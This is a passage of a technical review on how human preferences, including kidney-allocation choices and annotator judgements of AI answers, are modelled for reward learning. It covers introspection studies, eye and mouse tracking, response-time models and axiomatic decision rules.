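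Even then, the Bradley-Terry model would give two patients equal utility if a person chose each half the time, whether that person had no opinion, thought the patients' claims were equally strong, or was torn between two principles. A designer might want to leave out the answers of someone with no opinion, accept either choice from someone who thinks the claims are equal, and give someone who is torn more time to think.

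### Consistent answers from a different process

People can also give the same answer every time they are asked while using a rule that isn't in the model. Someone who counts dependents only as "none" or "any" will always choose patient A over patient B, although the weighted sum favours B. Repeating the question would show that the answer is stable, but not which rule produced it.

The person who tallies features is an even clearer case, because their preferences among patients X, Y and Z will form the same cycle however often the researchers ask. Repeating the questions shows that the cycle is part of how the person decides and not a slip, but only because the researchers have asked about all three pairs.

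A person who answers inconsistently may still be deciding the way the model describes. Someone who used the weighted sum, with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, would give the same answer about A and B twice in a row only about 55 per cent of the time.

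## Asking people how they decided

People may know which rule they use to decide, so researchers can ask them. Interviews and written reasons can reveal rules that nobody thought to include in a model. But these accounts are good evidence about a model's form only if people can tell how they decide.

### The kidney interviews

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Participants imagined joining a hospital committee, as community members, to write the hospital's allocation rules. The interviewer first asked which features of a patient should and should not count, then went through a list of features the participant had not mentioned.

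Participants then made three choices between two patients while thinking aloud. The profiles listed years of life gained, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In the first comparison, the patients differed only on two features that the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers to them. Participants disagreed on both, with 14 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

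Finally, participants rated how well five strategies matched their own: following their gut, choosing what they would regret least, choosing what would satisfy them most, applying if-then rules with cutoffs, and weighing the features.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Four changed an opinion they had given earlier in the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted to know more about the patients. One participant first said that working hours should not matter, but began to use them as a sign of quality of life when a comparison proved difficult.

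People also counted the same feature, waiting time, for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some thought of the years spent on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. The reason can affect the form of the model. Someone who cares about the order of the queue might count every year equally, whereas four participants counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewer had told them that people live for five to ten years on dialysis on average, so the threshold may well have come from that.

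### Rules that a weighted sum leaves out

A linear model, such as the weighted sum, assumes that each unit of a feature adds the same amount to a patient's utility, whatever the patient's other features are. It also assumes that a large enough advantage on one feature can make up for a disadvantage on another. Participants described several rules that conflict with these assumptions:

| Reported rule | Example from the interviews | Assumption it breaks |
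|---|---|---|
| Any or none | Treating one dependent and two as equal, because a child would lose a parent either way | Each additional dependent adds the same amount |
| Ignoring small differences | Setting aside a two-year gap in waiting time and deciding on a five-year gap in life gained | Every difference counts in proportion to its size |
| Points | Giving A three points for dependents, years of life and weight, and B two for working hours and waiting time | The size of an advantage matters |
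| One prominent feature | Choosing a patient who would gain 20 years over one who would gain 10 but had a dependent, because of the years alone | Other features can make up for a disadvantage |
| Weights that depend on other features | Counting dependents only if they, or the patient, are young | A feature has the same weight for every patient |

Some of these rules need only a small change to the model, such as coding dependents as "none" or "any" or adding a separate feature for the dependents of young patients. Ignoring small differences is harder to model. Suppose someone ignores gaps of less than three years, and three patients would gain 10, 8 and 6 years. The person is indifferent between the first and second patients and between the second and third, but prefers the first to the third. No set of utilities can reproduce this, because if the first and third patients each have the same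 utility as the second, they have the same utility as each other. The model has to evaluate each pair of patients together instead of scoring each patient separately.

A points system has the same problem if it gives a point to whichever patient is better on each feature. The weighted sum can represent a system that gives a patient a point for meeting a fixed standard, such as a normal weight. The participant in the table seems to have used both kinds of point, and then gave extra importance to dependents and years of life.

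Similar descriptions can also refer to different procedures. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Another thought the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, so chose the patient who had waited longer. Both named one feature as decisive, but the second had apparently weighed the others first, a procedure much closer to a weighted sum.

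Some reports that seem to conflict with a weighted sum may be consistent with one. One participant said they put more weight on waiting time in the third comparison because the patients were more alike in other ways. The weight may have changed, but suppose waiting time always adds 0.4 to the utility of the patient who has waited longer. That is enough to put this patient ahead if they are 0.2 behind on the other features, but not if they are 1.0 behind. Someone with fixed weights might easily say that waiting time had more weight when the gap was 0.2.

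When participants rated the five strategies, most said that weighing the features described them best, and if-then rules came second. Those who discussed their weights could say only which features mattered more. Someone who computes a weighted sum could give such an order, but so could someone who ignores small differences or decides by the most important feature, so the ratings are weak support for a linear model. Keswani and colleagues found the ratings less informative than what people said during the comparisons, partly because many participants described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided.

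In the interviews, people described rules that a standard linear model cannot represent. Three comparisons per person are too few to show how well those rules predict a person's choices. The sample was also small, mostly female and politically liberal on average, so the number of people who reported each rule is weak evidence of how common it is.

### Misreporting the causes of a choice

The best-known case against relying on people's reports of how they decided is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

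In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, and said that these had made them like him less. But he had the same accent in both versions, and most students who saw the warm version found it attractive. The students' opinion of the teacher had influenced their opinion of his accent, which was the reverse of what the cold group reported.

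Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to how they reach their judgements, and that when asked for a cause, they pick one that seems plausible. In one study they reported, a particular passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact of an extract from a novel. Readers still said the passage had increased the impact, and people who had read the extract without it predicted the same effect.

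These experiments don't establish how often people are wrong about ordinary choices, because the researchers looked for situations in which they expected errors. The researchers also predicted that reports would be accurate when a cause was both noticeable and plausible. The number of dependents in a patient's profile meets both conditions, but few people would think of a patient's position on the screen as a reason, so an interview is more likely to miss the effect of position than the effect of dependents. However, people might name dependents simply because everyone knows they could matter. Such a report could be correct but reveal nothing about how that person differs from others.

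*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study are mistaken about what introspection should tell us. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position had made it seem so. Someone modelling these choices would need to include position and discover its effect by rearranging the stockings.

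### Defending a choice they did not make

The stockings study found an error by comparing a group's choices with its explanations, so it could not show which individuals were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested individual explanations. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

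Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes trials where they said only afterwards that they had noticed. Their explanations for the switched choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for choices they had really made. Some explanations referred to features that only the rejected face had. Others clearly described the original choice. One participant, for example, praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. The researchers called the failure to notice choice blindness.

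Annotators can show the same effect. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer, with a request for a written justification. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected answer, with a heading that identified it as the worker's choice. Workers objected in only 18 of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

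One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus as a bright "star" in the morning sky. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing its claim about the object's brightness.

The 200 justifications were not all like this:

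| What the justification drew on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 are clear cases of people inventing reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu interprets the 69 as implicit memory of the original choice. Some of those participants may have remembered their reason and not read the page again, in which case the justification could be accurate. Language models sorted the justifications, and a second round of checks moved 13 to another category, so the exact shares are uncertain. Nine people who had not objected to the switch when it happened described it in a questionnaire afterwards, so people who don't object have not always failed to notice.

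Because the swap came after the choice, the experiment is stronger evidence about explanations than about choices. Professional annotation tools often keep both answers on screen, which should make a switch easier to notice. Still, people can evidently give a fluent and specific justification without having chosen for that reason. This matters for reward models that learn from annotators' explanations as well as their choices.

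Many explanations from the same person can reveal more about that person than a single explanation can. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four annotators each judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. After the influence of the sentences being judged was reduced, a classifier given a single label and explanation identified the annotator 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same annotator, it was 96 per cent accurate. A second dataset, on how closely two sentences match in meaning, showed a similar pattern.

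Annotators therefore have stable ways of answering and explaining, though these are often hard to separate from the subject matter in a single explanation. Some of these habits are stylistic, such as writing at length or using words like "might". A person could also give the same kind of reason every time and be wrong about it every time. Because the habits are stable, researchers can reliably describe an annotator's explanations, but they still can't tell whether those explanations match how the annotator decided.

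### Reports made during the decision

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that reliability depends on what people are asked to report and when. People can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory, and if they say it straight away, they don't have to reconstruct it. If a researcher waits until the end of a long experiment to ask "How did you do these tasks?", people have to combine fragments of memory with guesswork.

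On this view, many of the errors Nisbett and Wilson found came from asking people about things they had never attended to. A shopper who never thought about an item's position could only infer whether it had mattered. Ericsson and Simon add that people can report less about a process once practice has made it automatic. A report is therefore better evidence for what it contains than for what it leaves out. For example, obesity could still have affected a participant's choice even if the participant never mentioned it.

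In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule on each trial. In all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. The agreement is impressive, but someone who has just announced a rule may follow it to be consistent.

In the kidney interviews, participants thought aloud while they compared patients, then answered a general question about their strategy. Keswani and colleagues found the thinking aloud more useful, as this account would predict. However, the interviewer also asked for reasons. According to Ericsson and Simon, voicing thoughts already in mind should not change how someone decides, but asking for information they would not otherwise attend to can. Some participants did change their views as they explained them. The interviews may therefore describe how people decide when they have to justify themselves, which could differ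 from how they answer dozens of survey questions alone.

### Comparing reports with choices

A better test is to fit models to a person's choices and compare the results with what the person reports. Early studies of this kind assumed that everyone used a weighted sum, so someone who correctly reported using a heuristic could seem mistaken. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) allowed for several ways of deciding in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine features. They then reported how much weight they had put on each feature and whether they had used each of three common heuristics. The researchers also estimated the weights and the use of heuristics from the choices.

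A weighted sum best described the choices of only 40 per cent of participants. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had expected an average of 0.44. Many people had used just one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high when those people were excluded.

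People were less successful at reporting how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent named the combination of heuristics that fitted their choices best, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. This would be a reason to trust participants in the kidney interviews more on which features mattered than on the rule they used.

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were only inferring their process from their own behaviour by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accuracy. Observers' estimates of the weights had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to name the best-fitting method. They seem to have known something about their decisions that was not apparent from the choices, which is hard to explain if their reports came only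 from shared ideas about what ought to matter.

Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the estimates, since a model fitted to choices can also identify the wrong rule. The participants also had advantages in reporting accurately, because the researchers had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, the choices were recent, and homes and films raise no moral questions that might tempt people to describe a more respectable rule. The accuracy of their reports varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of how well they understand themselves did not predict it, so an interviewer cannot use such ratings to identify the reliable participants.

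### Corroborating a reported rule

Researchers can test a reported rule as they would any other, on new choices where competing rules predict different answers. They first have to make the report precise. For example, "a small difference in waiting time doesn't matter" can be tested once the participant says how many years count as small. Researchers should fix that number before seeing the new answers.

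Suppose a participant reports ignoring waiting-time gaps of less than three years. To test this, the researcher could pair a patient who has waited two years longer with one who has another advantage, worth 0.6 in utility. If each year of waiting is worth 0.3, a weighted sum gives the first patient a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, while the reported rule gives 35 per cent. The researcher would typically need about 70 answers before they were 20 times as probable under the right rule as under the wrong one.

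A better question combines several small differences. Suppose one patient is ahead on three features, each by an amount that is worth 0.6 in the weighted sum but that the participant claims to ignore. The weighted sum gives that patient an 86 per cent chance of being chosen, while the reported rule gives 50 per cent. About ten answers would be enough to tell the two apart. The researcher should also test whether the participant ignores each difference when it appears alone, since a person who gives those features very little weight would answer the combined question in much the same way as someone who ignores small differences.

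Researchers could make a second comparison, based on the observers in the study of homes and films. Someone who has seen a participant's earlier choices could write a rule for that person, and researchers could test it on the same new questions as the participant's own rule. If the two rules predict equally well, the interview has provided little information beyond the choices. The food project made a related comparison between participants' written rules and learned models, but it did not select questions on which the two would predict different answers.

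Researchers can test an annotator's stated reason by editing the answers. If someone says they preferred an answer because it listed the steps, researchers could present the same content as a paragraph, either to that person after a delay or to others who gave the same reason. If the preference does not weaken, the list probably did not decide it. Researchers also need to test for effects that people rarely report, such as the order of the answers, whatever the annotators say.

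A control group is also useful, because the interview may affect later choices. This group would answer the new comparisons without having explained any earlier ones. If their choices follow different patterns from those of interviewed participants, the interviews have changed how people decide, as writing a rule did for one volunteer in the food project. This effect also means that when a prediction fails, the person may have described the rule wrongly or may have stopped using it after hearing themselves describe it.

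## Recording reading behaviour and response times

Interviews can change the decisions researchers want to study. Researchers can instead record what people look at, reread or spend time on while they decide, a method called process tracing. These records don't depend on how well people understand their own decisions, but researchers still have to work out what a long look or a slow answer means.

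### Uncovering text with a mouse

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) created a dataset called PreferRead to study how annotators read. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs of AI assistant answers each, with three people judging each of the 1,000 pairs. The screen showed a prompt above two answers, with all the text blurred. People moved the mouse over the text to reveal it a little at a time, and the software recorded which words they uncovered and for how long.

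The researchers counted the prompt or an answer as reread if someone moved to another section and later came back for at least a second. People reread something in 54 per cent of trials. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38 per cent, the rejected answer in 25 per cent and the prompt in 26 per cent. Among those who reread anything, 74 per cent returned to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were checking their choice before submitting it. The second reading could also have persuaded them, and there is no way to tell from the recordings which answer someone favoured when they went back.

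People rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped about 40 per cent more words in rejected answers than in chosen ones, probably because they often decided partway through that an answer was worse. On average, they uncovered 55 per cent of the words for at least 160 milliseconds, the threshold for counting a word as read. Many of the others were probably short words such as "a" and "the", which readers normally skip.

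A reward model, by contrast, processes every word of both answers. Suppose that an error lowers an answer's utility by 2 for anyone who notices it, and that the two answers are otherwise equally good. An annotator who reads the error chooses that answer with probability 0.12, and one who stops before the error does so with probability 0.5. If the error is near the end and half the annotators stop before reaching it, they choose the answer 31 per cent of the time overall. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would estimate that the error lowers utility by 0.8 rather than 2.

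A reward model trained on such choices could learn that errors matter less near the end of an answer. It would predict the annotators' choices well but misrepresent their standards, because they missed the late errors rather than forgave them. The model might instead apply what it learned from early errors to late ones, and would then score the answers more accurately but predict the choices less well. De Langis and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they could not test for either effect. They suggest asking annotators comprehension questions about the later parts of answers.

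Annotators who agreed had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58 and 57 per cent). Skipping may still do harm, because two people who both miss a late error may well agree. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). A single return to an answer may therefore be a check, and repeated returns may be a sign of doubt, but the differences are too small to identify individual labels as unreliable.

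The interface may have affected all these results. Uncovering text takes longer than ordinary reading, which gives people a reason to skip, and it prevents them from taking in a whole paragraph at a glance. On the other hand, participants were instructed to read both answers carefully, which paid annotators may not always do. In earlier experiments, this kind of mouse tracking agreed well with eye tracking, but most of the passages were only one or two sentences long.

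### Tracking eye movements in a laboratory

Eye trackers can record reading without blurring the text. In Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues' *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), 24 people read prompts and answers on an ordinary screen while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. The researchers took 360 prompts from an existing dataset and selected the two most contrasting answers to each. Participants read and rated each answer in turn, then chose between them. Three people received each set of prompts and could skip questions they did not feel qualified to judge.

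Participants looked directly at only about half the words, so the blurred text was probably not the only reason people skipped words in PreferRead. They also spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. These labels come from the original dataset, so some participants may have preferred the answer labelled rejected. The rejected answers were shorter, which could have affected how people read them.

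PreferRead's annotators, however, returned more often to the answer they preferred. The two results are compatible, because people may slow down over a confusing sentence in a bad answer and also go back to check a good one. A designer therefore cannot assume that more attention to an answer means the reader prefers it.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared reading times with language models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word when it processes the others. The weights in the original Llama 3.1 model generally matched people's reading times better than those in a reward model built from it. This is weak evidence about whether the reward model uses the same information as people, because a word can receive a lot of attention without changing the reward model's score, and because the researchers used whichever layer of each model matched people best.

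### Mouse and gaze signals in conversations

Both datasets used prompts and answers that someone else had collected. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people during their own conversations with language models. Online workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. In 695 cases they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Software recorded the mouse's position and estimated from a webcam where the person was looking, about ten times a second. Excluding workers with poor data left 59 people.

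Reward models that used only the text predicted about 55 per cent of the preferences, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the recordings and the lengths of the question and answers predicted 64 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 63 per cent without the gaze data and 61 per cent without the mouse data.

The 64 per cent accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 per cent, still higher than with text alone. Some features also covered the whole session, including the time people spent entering their preference, so part of the signal may have come after the decision.

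The mouse data were useful partly because people had to scroll. The mouse's position matched their gaze closely in medium and long answers but only loosely in short ones, which fitted on the screen. People who scrolled further into an answer were more likely to prefer it, which is consistent with PreferRead's results on skipping. Mouse data might be a much weaker signal on a page that showed every answer in full.

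Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization. Another language model rated their answers before and after training on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted from text raised the average rating by 0.12, compared with 0.35 when the predictions also used mouse data and 0.19 when they used both mouse and gaze data. The preference model that used both mouse and gaze data had predicted people's preferences most accurately, so higher accuracy did not lead to better training in this case.

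### What a response time adds

Response times are easier to record than gaze, and the drift-diffusion model relates them directly to utility. In this model, a person choosing between A and B builds up evidence, starting from 0. The total changes noisily at an average rate v, called the drift, which equals the utility of A minus the utility of B. The person chooses A if the total reaches a and B if it reaches −a. The boundary a represents caution, since someone with a higher boundary needs more evidence before choosing.

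Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from two formulas for this model, with the noise set to one unit:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If v is 0, the mean time is a².

Both formulas follow from averages that the noise cannot change. First, the noise cancels out on average, so the average total at the moment of choice must equal v times the mean time. That total is a with probability P(A) and −a otherwise, which gives:

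a × (2P(A) − 1) = v × mean time

Second, the average of exp(−2v × total) starts at 1 and stays there, because the effects of the drift and the noise on it cancel exactly. At the moment of choice, this means:

P(A) × exp(−2av) + (1 − P(A)) × exp(2av) = 1

Solving this equation gives the formula for P(A), and putting the result into the first equation gives the mean time. With a = 1, some typical values are:

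| Drift v | P(A) | Mean time | Mean signed choice | Signed choice ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 4 |

A modeller who ignores response times can use only the first formula, which is the Bradley-Terry model with every difference in utility multiplied by 2a. The two models of choice are identical when a = 1/2. The drift-diffusion model therefore predicts choices in the same way as the Bradley-Terry model, but also predicts response times.

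The last two columns show how to use that prediction. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean signed choice is 2P(A) − 1, or tanh(av). Dividing this mean by the mean response time gives v/a, the utility difference relative to the person's caution. Response times are most informative when a preference is strong. As v rises from 2 to 4, the probability of choosing A hardly changes, but the mean time falls by about half.

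### Theorems and simulations

If people followed this model exactly, recording response times would greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when utility is a weighted sum, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the weights, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly. For a single pair of options with a = 1, their formulas imply that an estimate from choices alone needs about 1.2 times as many answers to reach the same precision when v is 0.5, about 7 times when v is 2, and 186 times when v is 4.

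The method needs an estimate of the mean response time for each pair, which is difficult to get when most pairs receive only one answer. It therefore uses a loss in which small errors in the estimated times have almost no effect on the estimated utilities. Training with this loss outperformed training on choices alone in all the simulations. One simulation used AI-generated images, but a scoring model and the drift-diffusion formulas generated both the choices and the response times.

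Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume less about the link between time and utility. Their method sorts one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 over another, the method treats the first preference as stronger. It uses only the order of the times and never compares one annotator's times with another's. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

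Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose that 70 per cent of people slightly prefer A, with v = 0.5, and the rest strongly prefer B, with v = −2. The average utility difference is −0.25, in B's favour, but with a = 1, A would receive 52 per cent of the choices. A group in which everyone very slightly preferred A would produce the same split, so one cannot tell from anonymous choices alone that B has the higher average utility.

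Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can reveal the group's average preference, even if each person answers only once. Their method weights each choice by its own response time. With a = 1, a choice made at time 0.25 has a weight of about 3, one at time 0.5 a weight of 1, and one at time 1 a weight of 0.16. Quick choices for B therefore count for more than slow choices for A, and the weighted average approaches −0.25 as the number of people grows. Dividing the group's mean signed choice by its mean time would still slightly favour A in this example. The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the researchers estimate mainly from the quickest responses.

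In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study the related problem of adapting to a new person. Their model sees a few of the person's choices and predicts others without further training. They prove that it can fail for some people even with unlimited examples, but that it succeeds if it also has response times averaged over several people with the same preferences. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, so it shows a limit of that network and not of choices in general, since enough choices from one person would reveal the weights behind them if those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

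The researchers also ran simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Using response times raised its accuracy for new kinds of people from 69 to 88 per cent, but lowered it from 93 to 91 per cent for people like those in the training data.

### Tests with real response times

Far fewer results come from people's actual response times. In one experiment, people chose between a smaller amount immediately and $10 after a delay. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fitted a separate model to each of 100 participants in this experiment, using 100 choices for training and about 40 for testing. The 2026 study of mixed populations pooled choices from 98 of the same people and tried to recover their average weights for money and delay. Sun and colleagues used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods,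 knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they picked.

| Test | Measure | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money now or later, each person separately | Wrong predictions | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Money now or later, anonymous answers pooled | Angle between estimated and target weights | About 6.5° | About 3.6° |
| Foods, new people, 4 examples | Correct predictions | 58.1% | 60.5% |
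| Foods, new people, 16 examples | Correct predictions | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped in every row, but by much less than one might expect from the theorems. In the first row, the models that used them made about one fewer mistake in every 80 predictions. The times still affected the conclusions about individuals, since these models described almost 90 per cent of participants as more patient. In the second row, the target weights came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, so the test shows that the times helped recover what those individual models would predict.

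Only one of these tests used real response times from people comparing language-model answers. Kaufmann and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared answers, with four judgements per pair. Ranking comparisons by response time did not help, even when they accounted for differences between annotators and in text length. They suggest that the times were too noisy because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and justify their choice.

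Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better and raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 percentage points. But, as with the kidney scores, wide agreement does not necessarily mean a strong preference. Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

### Reading time, distraction and caution

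The drift-diffusion formulas describe the time spent deciding, but a recorded time also includes reading and moving the mouse. If this added 0.5 to every time in the earlier table, dividing signed choices by times would give 0.98 instead of 2 for the strong preference and 0.32 instead of 0.5 for the weak one. The strong preference would then appear about three times as strong as the weak one instead of four.

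A constant delay is fairly easy to estimate and subtract. Reading time is harder because it depends on the answers. At the speeds in PreferRead, another 100 words would take about half a minute, so a comparison between two long answers could look like a close decision even if one was clearly better. Subtracting an estimate of reading time would not fully solve this, since people seem to form their judgement while they read. An annotator who sees a serious mistake in the first line may finish quickly because the decision was easy, and the short reading time is then evidence of a strong preference.

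Distraction has a similar effect. If an annotator answers the phone in the middle of an easy comparison, the long response time will look like a sign of weak preference. The ranking method limits this error, because a very long pause can only move that comparison to the bottom of the annotator's list. Careless, quick answers may be a greater problem for the method designed for mixed populations. That method gives the most weight to the quickest choices, so someone who clicks without reading would have more influence than someone who thinks carefully.

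People also differ in caution. Take two people with the same utility difference of 0.5, one with a boundary of 1 and the other with a boundary of 2:

| | Less cautious (a = 1) | More cautious (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mean time | 0.92 | 3.05 |
| Estimate of v from choices, assuming a = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimate of v from choices ÷ times, assuming a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

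A modeller who assumes that both people have a boundary of 1 would overestimate the cautious person's preference from choices alone and underestimate it by dividing choices by response times. With enough answers from each person, the modeller could avoid both errors by multiplying the two estimates. If v is the preference and a is the boundary, the first estimate gives av and the second gives v/a, so their product is v². Annotation projects rarely have enough answers from each person for this, and someone's caution may change as they get tired or learn the task.

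When a method pools anonymous answers, a group of careful annotators would have less influence than a quick group with equally strong preferences. Even if everyone were equally cautious, response times alone could not confirm the assumption that two people with the same drift have equally strong preferences.

### Does a better estimate confirm the process?

If response times improve a model's predictions, they contain information about preferences. But the improvement doesn't show that people decide by building up noisy evidence towards a boundary, because many other decision processes also make people slower when options are close. For example, someone who compares numbers of dependents first, and looks at years of life gained only to break a tie, would choose faster when the numbers of dependents differ than when they are equal. Kaufmann and colleagues' method could still benefit from such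 response times, because it assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences.

In the money experiment, the drift-diffusion model was also more accurate than a model in which the two options race separately towards a threshold, with an error rate of 6.3 per cent compared with 12.2 per cent. When fitted to choices alone, the drift-diffusion model is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model, which does not describe how a decision unfolds over time. This version still had an error rate of only 7.5 per cent, so most of the advantage did not depend on response times.

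A stricter test is whether the model predicts the response times themselves. Echenique and colleagues (2025) report that about 95 per cent of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, and they regard this as accurate. But if the simple drift-diffusion model were exactly right, only about 80 per cent would fall in this range. The observed times were apparently less spread out than the model predicted, perhaps because each included a similar amount of reading time.

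The simple model also predicts that someone who faces the same pair repeatedly will take the same average time whichever option they choose. But in the difficult kidney comparisons, people took longer on average when they didn't give their usual answer. This could still fit the model if the averages mix people with strong and weak preferences, since those with weak preferences would be slower and change their answers more often. Researchers would need many repetitions from each person to test this explanation.

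Researchers could also test whether the drift v and the boundary a measure what they are supposed to. Asking people to hurry should lower the boundary without changing the drift, and making one option better should change the drift but not the boundary. If asking people to hurry also changed the estimated drift, the drift would not measure only utility.

Gaze data provide a further test. Ian Krajbich and colleagues extended the model so that the drift changes as the person looks from one option to another. In this version attention influences the choice, whereas people in PreferRead may have returned to an answer because they already preferred it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying how long each answer stays on screen and checking whether the choices change.

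Even if the drift-diffusion model passed all these tests, it would describe only how a decision unfolds over time. The drift is a single number, which could come from a weighted sum of every feature or from a rule that counts dependents only as "none" or "any". Researchers have also applied drift-diffusion models to choices about kidneys, but they still have to specify which features determine the drift and how people combine them.

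## Building decision rules into the learned model

Interviews, reading records and response times can suggest which rule a person uses, but someone still has to turn that rule into a model. Another approach is to start with a model that has room for the rules people report, and let each person's choices determine the details. Cousins and colleagues designed such a model for kidney decisions. It learns how a person edits each feature, then combines the edited features by a fixed rule:

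H(x1, x2) = σ(Σ h_i(x1_i) − Σ h_i(x2_i))

Here H(x1, x2) is the probability of choosing patient x1 over patient x2, and x1_i is patient x1's value for feature i. The editing function h_i assigns points to each possible value of that feature. The sums run over all the features, and σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic.

In a weighted sum, every h_i is a straight line. In this model, h_i can be a step, for someone who counts dependents only as "none" or "any"; a flat line, for someone who ignores the feature; or a curve that levels off, for someone who cares less about each additional year of life.

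A conditional version lets one feature change how the person edits the others:

H(x1, x2) = σ(Σ h_i,c1(x1_i) − Σ h_i,c2(x2_i))

The labels c1 and c2 are the two patients' values on the condition feature. If that feature is the number of dependents, years of life can follow one curve for patients with dependents and another for patients without.

### Five axioms

Cousins and colleagues derive both formulas from axioms, which are basic requirements on a person's choices.

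| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | H(x1, x2) = 1 − H(x2, x1) | Swapping the patients' positions makes no difference |
| Weak transitivity | H(x1, x3) = f(H(x1, x2), H(x2, x3)), with f continuous | The first two comparisons determine the third |
| Codomain span | For every x1 and every p between 0 and 1, some x2 has H(x1, x2) = p | Every patient has a rival for every possible probability |
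| Noninteractive compositionality | H(x1, xab) = g(H(x1, xa), H(x1, xb)) | The effect of changing two features follows from the effect of changing each one |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same, if neither changed feature is a condition feature | Condition features can alter the effects of other features |

In the last two rows, xa is patient x1 with one feature changed, xb is x1 with a different feature changed, and xab is x1 with both changes.

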